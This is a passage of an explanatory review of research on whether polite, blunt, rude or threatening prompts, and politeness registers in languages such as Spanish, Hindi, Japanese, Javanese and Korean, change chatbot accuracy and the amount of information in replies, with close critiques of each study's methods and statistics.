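The wording made a large difference on some individual questions. On one, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording than with the other, and on another it was 63 points lower. Luck doesn't produce gaps that large over 100 attempts, so a polite word can determine whether a model gets a particular question right. But the gains and losses cancelled out over the whole set, and Meincke and colleagues could find no reason why the same wording helped on one question and hurt on another. These swings also help explain the first Penn State result,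 because a few of them in a set of only 50 questions could produce a four-point gap.

For fairness, it matters more that the effects of style cancel out across questions than that they change the answers to individual ones. A style that helps on some questions and hurts on others makes a chatbot less reliable for everyone. It would put a group at a disadvantage only if that group tended to ask the questions on which its own style did badly.

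Other features of a prompt mattered more than courtesy. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction on how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1.

The same team later tested the popular idea that models perform better when threatened, which the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had helped to spread. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried threats, offers of money and emotional appeals on five models and two sets of difficult questions. The threats included punching the model, reporting it to the personnel department and kicking a puppy. The team found no meaningful overall effect, although scores on single questions again changed by up to 36 points in either direction.

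In one of their exceptions, a prompt written as an email threatening to shut the model down if it failed sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. So when a threat lowers a score, as it did for GPT-5-nano in May, the model may have replied to the threat rather than reasoned badly.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, avoided the main statistical weakness of the Penn State series. They asked each of 1,446 questions from six subjects ten times, then averaged the ten results into one score per question before comparing tones. The repeated runs made each score steadier but did not count as extra questions. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout with no opening sentence, a very polite one and an insult. The polite opening and the insult came from Dobariya and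 Kumar.

Four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, which is not many more than the two or three that chance alone should produce. Three of the four were in philosophy and one was in law. In philosophy, an insult lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama by about three points each, but great politeness also lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about two.

Accuracy was higher without the insult in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved it and lower in only five, though the size of the difference was less consistent. When Cai and colleagues pooled philosophy, law and American history, the insult still lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.9 points. It had no significant effect on Gemini anywhere. Insults therefore probably make some models slightly less accurate, and this larger test doesn't support the idea that they help.

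Anger without an insult has about as little effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences before questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The angry ones included "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" In school mathematics, anger lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Effects were larger and less consistent on questions about how people feel and behave, where a model might reasonably treat the writer's mood as part of the problem. A language model wrote some of the emotional sentences, but the results were similar when four graduate students wrote their own for a set of medical questions.

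None of these academic experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. In their first paper, Dobariya and Kumar suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone and focus on the question. GPT-5-nano's near-perfect scores on the easy set are consistent with that idea, but a model that is sensitive to tone could also score that well on easy questions. A fair test of a stronger model would have to use questions that it gets wrong fairly often.

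### What this means for people who are merely blunt

Few people talk to chatbots as researchers did in these experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed users' tone as blunt (terse commands or bare requests) in 81.5 per cent of them, neutral in 11.6 per cent and polite in 5.6 per cent. Only 0.9 per cent were rude and 0.4 per cent deferential. The largest losses of accuracy, from threats and flattery, therefore come from styles that hardly anyone uses.

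For most users, the relevant comparison is between a polite request and a neutral one. In the May test, polite prompts scored 2.1 points higher than neutral ones on Flash Lite and 0.5 points higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.3 points lower on GPT-4o and 1.3 points lower on GPT-5-nano. Only the 0.5-point difference was statistically significant, and its significance depends on counting repeated runs.

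Even the largest of these differences would create only a small gap in accuracy between groups of users. If one community said "please" in 10 per cent of its requests to chatbots and another in 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, a benefit of 2.1 points would give the first community about one more right answer in a thousand.

The experiments may understate the effect of bluntness, though. Dobariya and Kumar, like Cai and colleagues, included the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question" in their standing instructions, so even their neutral and rude prompts contained a "please". The Wharton team's order comes closer to a request with no courtesy at all, but hardly anyone says "I order you" to a chatbot.

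A more serious limit is that the researchers changed only the opening sentence. The question that followed was always in the same careful written English, whereas a person's style affects the whole message, including its grammar, word choice and what it leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that the wording of the question could matter more than tone. When they paraphrased the mathematics questions as well as adding emotion, accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 7.8 points, nearly always more than when they only added an emotional sentence. Some of the paraphrases may have made the questions less clear, which is a risk in any matched rewriting, but a user who words a problem awkwardly may do the same.

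*Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how changes in wording affect models' performance, also found that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model. Padding the prompt with extra text made one model much worse at mathematics, while another held up well and even improved with some changes. A polite or hostile opening also adds text, so researchers can't tell whether a model is responding to the tone or just to the extra words unless they also test a neutral sentence of the same length.

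Multiple-choice tests also leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. A bare "B" scores as highly as a full explanation, so a model could tell blunt users much less than polite ones and still get the same marks for both. Mehta and colleagues rated whole responses and found that polite prompts improved the average quality of responses by up to 11 per cent, though not in every language or model.

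## Do some styles draw more information out of a chatbot than others?

Elsweiler and colleagues measured how much a chatbot tells people who ask in different ways. They counted the words and "information nuggets" (small, useful facts the chatbot had not already given) in its replies, rather than marking answers right or wrong. They first sorted real people's conversations into styles, then had language models imitate those styles thousands of times. Simulated cooks who asked plenty of questions got up to 90 per cent more words and 38 per cent more nuggets than those who mostly typed "next". Kilian (2026) presents this as a fairness problem in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2026*, the University of Regensburg's announcement of the study.

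### Thirty people and a recipe

The real conversations came from an experiment by Frummet, Speggiorin and colleagues (2024), *Cooking with Conversation*. Native English speakers from Britain and the United States worked through a recipe, such as duck à l'orange or cheese soufflé, with what they believed was a chatbot, though a researcher was typing the replies. They read each step, looked at pictures and asked whatever they imagined they would want to know, without cooking anything. Half of them had an active assistant, which hinted that it had interesting background to share, and half had a passive one, which only answered questions.

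Elsweiler and colleagues used the passive conversations because most chatbots also wait for a question. They report 30 of these, although the original design split 48 people evenly, which implies 24. A linguist labelled each message for features such as thanks, praise, apologies and the form of the request. A second linguist relabelled six of the conversations and agreed perfectly on "please", thanks and praise, but poorly on direct requests, of which there were only six in all. A program then grouped people with similar counts of these features.

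| Style | People | How they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-polite | 1 | Thanks, praise, many questions, hints and even an apology, but never "please" |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | Indirect requests, thanks, praise and the most frequent use of "please" |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | Many varied questions, with moderate courtesy |
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | "Next", few questions and hardly any thanks |

More than half of the participants were hyper-efficient, which is consistent with *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, where a large majority of conversations were blunt. If brief users do get worse service, the problem affects most users.

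The groups differ in more than courtesy, however. The program worked from total counts, not proportions, so anyone who talked more scored higher on nearly every feature. Elsweiler and colleagues also counted questions that ask for information as polite, on the grounds that they show interest in what the other speaker has to say, as they often do between people. But a user who writes "How deep should the scoring be?" is asking for a fact, and one who writes "Next step" is not, so these two messages differ in content as well as style.

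### One model cooks, another answers

In the second stage, one language model played the cook and another played the assistant. Elsweiler and colleagues told the cook model to use either one of the four styles or a fifth, impolite style that they had made up. Their descriptions of the four styles included how often to thank, hint or ask. The assistants were small versions of DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers ran every combination of the five styles, six recipes and three assistants 200 times, for a total of 18,000 conversations.

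For each step of a recipe, the researchers prepared neutral questions about the task, the science and the history, such as how scoring a duck's skin affects the way its fat melts. The simulated cook rephrased these questions in its own style and could ask up to two before moving on. In about 15 per cent of cases, mostly science and history questions, the researchers had the assistant apologise for not knowing the answer, to see how each kind of cook responded.

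Another language model counted the nuggets, a task that is hard even for people. When Frummet and colleagues asked three annotators to count the nuggets in a sentence explaining that tapioca is a starch from the roots of the cassava plant, they counted three, two and one. On 158 test steps, the model's counts in the later study were off by 0.8 nuggets on average, but they matched human counts almost as closely as two human coders matched each other. These errors should largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, unless the model is more likely to overcount when a reply is long.

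### Many more words, somewhat more facts

The table compares hyper-efficient cooks with engagement-seeking ones. In each cell, the first figure is for the hyper-efficient cooks.

| Assistant | Words per step | Nuggets per step | Nuggets per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42.6 → 76.9 (+81%) | 1.59 → 2.16 (+36%) | 1.93 → 1.61 (−17%) |
| Llama | 42.8 → 69.8 (+63%) | 1.87 → 2.26 (+21%) | 2.51 → 1.91 (−24%) |
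| Qwen | 30.3 → 57.5 (+89%) | 1.46 → 2.02 (+38%) | 2.45 → 2.03 (−17%) |

The engagement-seeking cooks learned about half a nugget more at each step, which would add up to four to six extra facts over a ten-step recipe. They also had to read much more to get them. Brief cooks got fewer facts in total but more per word. (The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so dividing the second column by the first gives higher figures, though brief cooks still come out ahead.)

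Beyond 50 to 100 words per step, extra text added very little, often less than half a nugget. This may be partly because the researchers pooled all the assistant's replies within a step and counted each fact only once, so an answer that repeated earlier facts added words but no nuggets. The planned apologies also added words without facts, and cooks who asked more questions probably received more apologies.

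Courtesy alone can't explain which cooks got the most information. The engagement-seeking cooks were less courteous than the hyper-polite ones but got more nuggets from all three assistants. The polite and engaged cooks, who said "please" more than anyone, got fewer words than the impolite cooks. Despite their insults and complaints, the impolite cooks also got 9 to 13 per cent more nuggets than the hyper-efficient ones.

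### What rudeness costs

The next table compares polite and engaged cooks (first figure) with impolite ones (second figure). The last column shows how many nuggets the assistant gave per watt-hour of electricity it used.

| Assistant | Words per step | Nuggets per step | Nuggets per watt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50.2 → 66.2 (+32%) | 1.87 → 1.73 (−8%) | 1.98 → 1.33 (−33%) |
| Llama | 53.2 → 63.2 (+19%) | 2.03 → 2.11 (+4%) | 2.53 → 2.01 (−21%) |
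| Qwen | 38.3 → 44.4 (+16%) | 1.68 → 1.63 (−3%) | 2.25 → 1.64 (−27%) |

Elsweiler and colleagues write at one point that impolite cooks typically got shorter replies than polite and engaged ones, but in their own figures every assistant gave the impolite cooks longer replies. The difference in nuggets was small, and for Qwen it could be due to chance. So the impolite cooks learned roughly as much as the polite ones but had to read more. The extra words may have been apologies or responses to complaints such as "This is irrelevant!", which call for a reply but no new facts.

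The abstract also overstates the cost in energy. It reports that impolite users got up to 48 per cent fewer nuggets per watt-hour than polite ones. In the results, polite cooks got 48.7 per cent more than impolite cooks from DeepSeek, and that puts the impolite cooks about 33 per cent lower, not 48. (In the same way, a price that rises from £100 to £150 goes up by 50 per cent, but a fall back to £100 is a drop of only a third.)

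An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding on length. In *Human-computer pragmatics trialled*, Quan and Chen (2024) asked ChatGPT 200 questions they had written at four levels of politeness and collected one answer to each. The less polite questions drew shorter and less positive answers, and ChatGPT seemed least forthcoming with blunt or offensive questions.

The two results can be reconciled because Quan and Chen measured single answers, whereas Elsweiler and colleagues added up all the replies within a recipe step. A rude cook who complains about the first reply gets a second one, so the total can rise even if each reply is shorter.

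The result also depends on which styles are compared. The impolite cooks got more words than the polite and engaged ones but fewer than the hyper-polite and engagement-seeking ones, so comparing only rude cooks with very polite ones would have shown shorter replies to rudeness here as well. Quan and Chen also count blunt questions as less polite. The hyper-efficient cooks, who were blunt without being hostile, got the shortest replies, which agrees with the ChatGPT result.

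Kumar and Dobariya also found that the effect of tone on the length of an answer varied from one model to the next. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that even two models from the same company differed. When prompts in Chinese became extremely rude, GPT-3.5's replies grew longer and GPT-4's grew shorter. There is no good reason to expect all chatbots to respond to insults in the same way.

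### Did brief users get less, or ask for less?

The biggest problem with the cooking study is that its engaged cooks may have got more information because they asked more questions. Suppose one cook types "Next step" and is told to score the duck's skin and season it. Another gets the same instruction, then asks how deep to cut and why cutting helps the fat to melt. The second cook gets three replies instead of one, and so more information in total, even if the assistant would have answered any given message identically for both.

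The prepared questions partly solve this problem because they gave every cook the same kinds of thing to ask about. But each simulated cook decided when to move on, and the instructions for the hyper-efficient style were to ask little. The results per step therefore reflect both how fully the assistant answered each question and how many questions it was asked.

A few extra questions would be enough to produce the whole gap. In the original experiment, the human assistants' replies averaged 1.58 nuggets when participants asked for an explanation and 0.79 when they asked what to do. At that rate, one additional request for an explanation every three or four steps would account for the difference in nuggets between the engagement-seeking cooks and the hyper-efficient ones. People wrote those replies, so the figures are only a guide to what a small language model would do, but they show that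 the gap could arise without unequal treatment.

A fairer comparison would use only the replies to one prepared question that both brief and engaged cooks asked. This can be done with existing data, since Elsweiler and colleagues published the conversations and recorded the step, question type and wording of every message. If the brief cook's "How deep?" drew fewer facts than the engaged cook's longer version, that would be a style effect. If the replies were equally full, nearly all of the difference would come from the number of questions.

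In the closest thing to such a test, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025), marketing researchers examined whether politeness affects what companies pay for AI. They took thousands of opening messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrite each polite message as a plain one and each plain message as a polite one, without changing the request. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept the 15,961 pairs whose versions differed in length by at most five tokens, and sent both versions to the same model.

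With the content held fixed, plain messages got replies about 14 tokens, or 3 per cent, longer than polite ones did, after allowing for the length of the prompt. In the cooking study, by contrast, hyper-efficient cooks got 39 to 47 per cent fewer words than engagement-seeking ones. Alavi and colleagues also asked 401 people to rate replies to 20 of the pairs on a seven-point scale. Replies to plain messages averaged 5.37 and replies to polite ones 5.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

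This is good evidence that users lose little or nothing by leaving out "please", at least with GPT-4-Turbo. It is weaker evidence that politeness shortens replies. About four in five of the original messages were plain, so most of the polite versions were the model's rewrites, and any other change made in rewriting would show up as an effect of politeness. Alavi and colleagues also didn't count the facts in replies or test messages as bare as "next". Their plain messages were still complete instructions, whereas a one-word message doesn't specify how much the user wants to know.

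If differences in how much information users want explain most of the gap, the case for calling it unfair is much weaker, because someone who wants only the next instruction and gets it has no complaint. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, conversations grew longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns for trivial private tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. People in general seem to adjust how much they ask, but these averages cover users of every tone, so they don't establish that blunt users in particular ask for more when the stakes are high.

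How much people ask depends partly on how the assistant behaves. In the experiment by Frummet and colleagues, participants asked the active assistant 309 questions and the passive one 211. A larger share of the questions to the active assistant were requests for explanations (38 per cent against 25), and its users received more information, 15.9 nuggets per conversation compared with 9.1. The researchers assigned people to the two assistants at random, so the active assistant's hints probably caused these differences. Some participants ignored the hints, including one who answered "Next" when the assistant mentioned that there were three possible ways to make a sauce.

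People who asked little of a passive assistant may have missed things they would have wanted to know. This matters most for beginners, who can't ask how deep to score a duck if they don't know the depth makes a difference. But a polite beginner who asked nothing would miss as much as a blunt one who also asked nothing.

### How much the simulated cooks resemble real ones

Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of task, began with a small and unrepresentative sample, drew one of their four styles from a single person, and tested only small models. Those models are also well behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, which may be better at judging how much detail a short request calls for. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with these newer chatbots.

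Their list omits the use of simulated users, which may matter as much. Two linguists read 50 of the test conversations and identified the intended style in 92 and 96 per cent of them. The styles were therefore recognisable, but not necessarily realistic.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones directly. In its tests, 451 people and 31 models played customers asking a customer service program to change a flight or return an order. The models were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the assistants in the cooking study, scored 35.2 out of 100 for how closely its style as a customer matched people's. Separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another.

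The differences between simulated users and people matter particularly for the cooking study. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their messages and used polite wording in 39.2 per cent, compared with 9.8 and 19.9 per cent for real customers. These simulated customers were not told to adopt a particular style, so the excess might be smaller for a model told to be brief. But if simulated cooks also ask too many questions, the totals for each style would be wrong, and the gap between styles could be too large or too small, depending on which style had the most extra questions.

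The cooking study also doesn't connect its styles to any social group, though Frummet and colleagues did look at age. In a survey of 200 people, those over 45 were less interested than younger people in hearing about the history and science of a recipe. But in the conversations, older and younger participants asked similar numbers and kinds of questions and got similar amounts of information. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but this is one more case in which survey answers did not predict how people behaved with an assistant.

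A nugget about the history of béchamel counts as much as a warning not to cut into the meat, though only the warning affects how the dish turns out. Elsweiler and colleagues want future studies to check whether the number of nuggets is related to task success, accuracy and satisfaction. None of the 30 participants or 18,000 simulated cooks actually cooked a duck, so that check would have to begin with people who do.

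## Does the manner that works best depend on the language?

Nearly all the accuracy experiments used English, so they can't show whether a chatbot responds to a blunt Japanese request as it does to a blunt English one. For *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. In English, level 8 begins "Could you please answer the question below?", level 4 is the plain instruction "Answer the question down below", and level 1 calls the model a "scum bag" and threatens it.

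The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, and to Llama 2 in English, ChatGLM3 in Chinese and Swallow in Japanese. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are now far behind the leading chatbots. The models answered more than 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in each language, summarised news articles and took a test for stereotypes. The table gives the exam scores, which aren't comparable across languages because the questions differ and the highest possible score on the Chinese test was below 100.

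| Language and model | Most polite (level 8) | Best level | Rudest (level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 (level 8) | 51.9 |
| English, GPT-4 | 75.8 | 79.1 (level 4) | 76.5 |
| English, Llama 2 | 55.1 | 55.3 (level 7) | 28.4 |
| Chinese, GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 23.4 (level 5) | 19.6 |
| Chinese, GPT-4 | 29.7 | 30.6 (level 4) | 29.9 |
| Chinese, ChatGLM3 | 20.6 | 21.5 (level 6) | 20.7 |
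| Japanese, GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 (level 2) | 44.8 |
| Japanese, GPT-4 | 72.0 | 73.6 (level 4) | 71.2 |
| Japanese, Swallow | 38.2 | 39.3 (level 6) | 33.3 |

Yin and colleagues concluded that the best level of politeness differs by language, but their evidence comes mostly from GPT-3.5, which did best with great courtesy in English, moderate courtesy in Chinese and a rough command in Japanese. GPT-4 did best at politeness level 4 in all three languages, by less than half a point each time. Llama 2, ChatGLM3 and Swallow were each tested in only one language, so any difference between them may come from the model rather than the language.

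The rudest prompts, which combined an insult with a threat, usually lowered scores, and Llama 2 lost nearly half of its right answers.

The prompts also differed in whether they allowed the model to give reasons. At level 8, the English prompt told the model it didn't "need to provide any reasons", while the level 4 prompt forbade them. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct option number appeared anywhere in it. A model that explained its answer under the polite prompt could therefore gain marks by reasoning its way to the right option, or just by mentioning several options.

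GPT-4's English summaries averaged 68 words with the polite level 8 prompt and 58 with the level 2 prompt, but this difference may come from the prompts' length instructions rather than their politeness. The level 8 prompt said that the model didn't need to write more than three sentences, while the level 2 prompt told it never to write more than three. Scores for how well the summaries matched the reference versions barely changed.

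In the stereotype test, the models labelled sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", and Yin and colleagues counted how often the labels within a pair differed. In Chinese, GPT-4's labels differed in 31 per cent of the pairs about age at level 1, but in no more than 10 per cent at any other level. Its English results showed no such jump. Rudeness may bring out prejudice in Chinese, but a threat could also produce this result by making the labels more erratic. The English and Chinese tests also used different sentences.

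### Do chatbots give better answers to rude Spanish?

Mehta and colleagues extended the question to Hindi and Spanish and used newer models: Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3. A language model drafted their 1,500 prompts, and native or near-native speakers of each language revised them. The researchers published the prompts as a collection called PLUM. Each model answered every prompt with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, for a total of 22,500 answers.

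They report that courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. The next table gives the average quality scores, from 0 to 1, calculated from their detailed results for the five models and three conditions.

| Kind of prompt | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
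| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain…" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Plain | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

"Assertive" refers to the challenging prompts, which most people would call rude. In English, friendly prompts scored the same as challenging ones, and plain prompts scored higher than both.

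In English and Hindi, the differences between kinds of prompt could easily be due to chance, according to the researchers' statistical tests. Only Spanish shows a clear effect, with challenging prompts scoring 0.068 higher than friendly ones and condescending prompts 0.045 higher. No other pair of prompt types differed reliably, so even in Spanish there is no good evidence that rudeness works better than a plain request.

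Mehta and colleagues credit polite prompts with an improvement of up to 11 per cent, but it came from the earlier conversation, not the wording of the prompt. Llama 3's English answers averaged 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one. Across all five models, the difference was about 0.03, and it was statistically significant in English but not in Hindi or Spanish.

The scores are a bigger problem. Each averages eight automatic measures: how smoothly sentences follow one another, grammar, depth, relevance to the prompt, connection to the earlier conversation, absence of toxic language, conciseness and readability. None measures whether an answer is true. People checked the prompts, but Mehta and colleagues report no human check of the answers or their scores.

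Several of the measures rely on tools made for English. The readability score uses a formula based on the length of English words and sentences, and the grammar score comes from a program trained on English examples. The toxicity scores suggest how badly such tools can fail in other languages. With no earlier conversation, Gemini's answers to friendly prompts scored 0.94 for absence of toxicity in English but 0.54 in Hindi. The other four models also scored much lower in Hindi. It is far more likely that the detector handles Hindi poorly than that all five chatbots become abusive in it.

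Most of the Spanish result comes from one measure, depth, which is meant to capture how many topics an answer covers. A program estimates it from how widely the answer's words spread in meaning. Friendly Spanish prompts averaged 0.08 for depth and challenging ones 0.56. Since depth is an eighth of the total score, that difference contributes 0.060 of the 0.068 gap. With no earlier conversation, Gemini and GPT-4o mini both averaged exactly zero for depth across a hundred friendly prompts, which looks more like a fault in the measure than an accurate score.

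The published results also seem to contain errors. In English, Gemini's eight scores for condescending prompts with no earlier conversation match its scores for friendly prompts after a polite conversation to three decimal places, but the printed totals are 0.674 and 0.635. Until native speakers have rated the answers, the results don't justify advising Spanish speakers to be rude to chatbots, or concluding that chatbots have learned a preference for bluntness from Spanish speakers.

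### Politeness in the grammar

In languages where politeness is part of the grammar, even a bare command can be polite. Spanish has separate command forms for *tú*, the familiar "you", and *usted*, the formal one, so "explain" is *explica* to a friend and *explique* to a stranger. Hindi has three levels of "you", *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, and a command in the *āp* form is respectful even without a word for "please".

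Japanese has a more elaborate system, called *keigo*. As Yin and colleagues explain, some forms show respect for the other person's actions, others show humility about the speaker's own, and a third set marks formality in public. A speaker who mixes them up can sound rude while trying to be polite. Korean speakers show their relationship to the listener through verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which describes materials for training a banking chatbot, lists six speech styles marked this way, two of which are falling out of use.

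In Javanese, much of the vocabulary changes with the status of the person addressed. In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) describe four levels, from *ngoko*, for equals and people of lower status, to *krama alus*, for people of much higher status. "Buy sugar" is *tuku gula* in *ngoko* and *tumbas gendhis* in *krama*, the second-highest level.

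Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary of Javanese speech levels, and asked models to name the level of each. GPT-4o was right 53.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7 per cent, while a model that always answered *ngoko* would have scored 35 per cent. GPT-4o recognised 91 per cent of the *ngoko* sentences but only 26 per cent of the *krama* ones, and it never correctly identified *ngoko alus*, the slightly more respectful form of *ngoko*. About seven in ten of the sentences it labelled *krama alus*, the most refined level, belonged to another level.

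The task isn't inherently hard for a computer. A simple dictionary-lookup program got 88 per cent right, and a small model trained on the collection got 96 per cent. The large models probably lacked examples, because most collections of Javanese text consist largely of a few levels, especially *ngoko*.

The researchers also had models write short exchanges between people of different rank, such as a student and a teacher. The student should use *krama alus*, and the teacher may reply in *ngoko*. GPT-4o chose the right level for 43 per cent of opening lines and 60 per cent of replies, and explaining the rules in the prompt did not help. All the large models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

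More recent work suggests that speech levels are still difficult for language models. In *LoCar*, a project involving BMW, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models as assistants for Korean drivers. They told each assistant to use one of three speech levels and marked a reply as a failure if even one sentence departed from that level. The models often failed, and Jeong and colleagues describe the models' control of speech level as unstable.

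Jeong and colleagues first used other language models to judge the replies, but these confused the two politer levels and agreed with human judges only 69 per cent of the time. Adding a program that checks verb endings raised agreement to 94 per cent. Researchers who rely on a language model to label Korean prompts as polite or very polite could therefore mislabel many of them.

A model may understand users less well when they speak respectfully. That would be a more serious fairness problem than replying at the wrong level of politeness, which may offend a Korean driver asking for directions but doesn't make the directions wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), for which professional translators translated the same test questions into 19 of Indonesia's local languages, working in their native languages. For Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, they wrote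 both a casual and a formal version. The tests included reading comprehension, general knowledge, reasoning and translation.

In Javanese, every model did better with the casual version on every task. Aji and Cohn suggest this is because casual Javanese is more common in the text that models learn from, and note that even the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly casual. In Sundanese and Madurese, whose speakers use their formal registers more online, neither version did consistently better.

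The Javanese result is close to the unfairness at issue here, because it suggests that someone who addresses a chatbot as they would a stranger or an employer may get worse answers than someone who addresses it as a friend. But the translators changed the register of the whole text, including the passages the models had to read, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of how a request is worded. On average, a formal Javanese sentence and its casual equivalent also shared only 11 per cent of the words found in either. A model could therefore do worse with the formal version because it has learned fewer of its words, not because the wording is polite.

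### Matching politeness across languages

Researchers can't conclude that the best style differs by language unless their requests are equally polite in each one. Yin and colleagues took more care over this than most. Two of them, who knew all three languages, wrote requests at four basic levels of politeness. Native speakers helped expand these to eight levels, and other native speakers then ranked the results from most to least polite.

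Ranking prompts by politeness gives only their order within one language. It doesn't show that the fourth most polite request in Japanese is as polite as the fourth in English, or that the steps between levels are the same size. Japanese speakers placed the eight prompts at almost even intervals, while English speakers hardly distinguished levels 5, 6 and 7, which had average scores of 5.5, 5.8 and 6.0. Moving from level 5 to level 7 is therefore a clear change in Japanese but a slight one in English.

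The same politeness level can also suggest different settings in different languages. At level 3, the English prompt says "You are required to answer the question", which sounds like a stern official. The Japanese prompt uses *kotaeyo*, a command form that Yin and colleagues say is common in exams. A model might do well with it on exam questions because the two often appear together in its training data. In that case, the result would not be evidence that Japanese users should give orders.

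A challenging prompt in PLUM may not be equally rude in Hindi and Spanish, even though the reviewers agreed well on which of the five kinds each prompt belonged to. Mehta and colleagues asked reviewers to make the rudeness believable in each culture instead of translating English insults, which is sensible but gives up any exact match between languages. They also note that their prompts don't systematically cover regional varieties. A Spanish command that sounds normal in Buenos Aires may sound brusque in Bogotá.

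Models are also weaker in some languages, whatever the tone. Aji and Cohn found that most models did worse in Indonesia's smaller languages than in Indonesian. If a Buginese speaker gets worse answers than an Indonesian speaker, style may not be the cause. To separate the effect of style from that of language, researchers have to first compare polite and plain requests within each language, then compare the size of that difference across languages.

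By that method, GPT-4 is fairly consistent across languages in Yin and colleagues' results. Its scores were lower at level 8 than at level 4 by 3.3 points in English, 0.9 in Chinese and 1.7 in Japanese. GPT-3.5 is not consistent, since the most polite prompt raised its score by 2.2 points in English but lowered it by 2.5 in Chinese and 0.6 in Japanese.

### Could a model apply English manners to Polish?

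A model trained mostly on English might also apply English norms to other languages. Polish would make a good test, since Wierzbicka argued that Polish speakers use commands warmly where English speakers prefer questions. Researchers could give a model the same requests in two Polish wordings, an ordinary command and a literal translation of "Could you possibly…?" Polish speakers would rate both wordings for politeness, and English speakers would rate word-for-word English versions. Other Polish speakers would then score the answers without seeing how the requests were worded.

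If the model applied English norms, the ordinary command would get worse answers than the question, even though Polish speakers found nothing wrong with it. If the model had learned Polish norms, the command would do at least as well. General weakness in Polish would affect both wordings, so it could not by itself explain the difference between them.

The researchers would also have to rule out familiarity, because a model may do better with whichever wording it has seen more often. They could include requests that are common in Polish but would sound rude in English, and requests that are rare in Polish but would sound polite in English. Worse answers to the common requests would be strong evidence that the model applies English norms to Polish, because familiarity alone would make those answers better.

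Neither Yin and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues ran a test like this. In the Javanese results, every model did better with the casual version than the formal one. This fits familiarity better than the idea that models carry over a preference for courtesy from English, because that preference should have favoured the formal version.

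## Why would a model respond to manners at all?

The Javanese results suggest one reason style matters: a model performs better with wording that was more common in its training data. But familiarity can't explain everything, because "please" is very common, and it still helped on some questions and hurt on others. Researchers have proposed several other causes, ranging from ones tested by changing a model's training to untested guesses.

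### Every word enters the calculation

Dobariya and Kumar point out that every token in a prompt can influence every token in a language model's answer, whereas a human expert can set a threat aside and concentrate on the question. The model has no separate stage that removes the courtesies before it works on the request.

Most of that influence passes through a calculation called attention. As the model processes a word, it gives each word in view a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The weight of a word with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the words in view. If the words "score" and "duck" get scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73 and 27 per cent. If the user adds "please" and that word gets a score of 0, the weights become 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

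This explains how a polite word can change an answer, but not whether it will or in which direction. Any other added word would also shift the weights. Mehta and colleagues describe a more specific proposal by Zarra and Chiheb that polite words act as a bias, an extra quantity in the attention calculation. Zarra and Chiheb tested 150 pairs of prompts on the model DistilGPT2 and found that its output was 14.1 per cent more linguistically sophisticated after the polite prompts.

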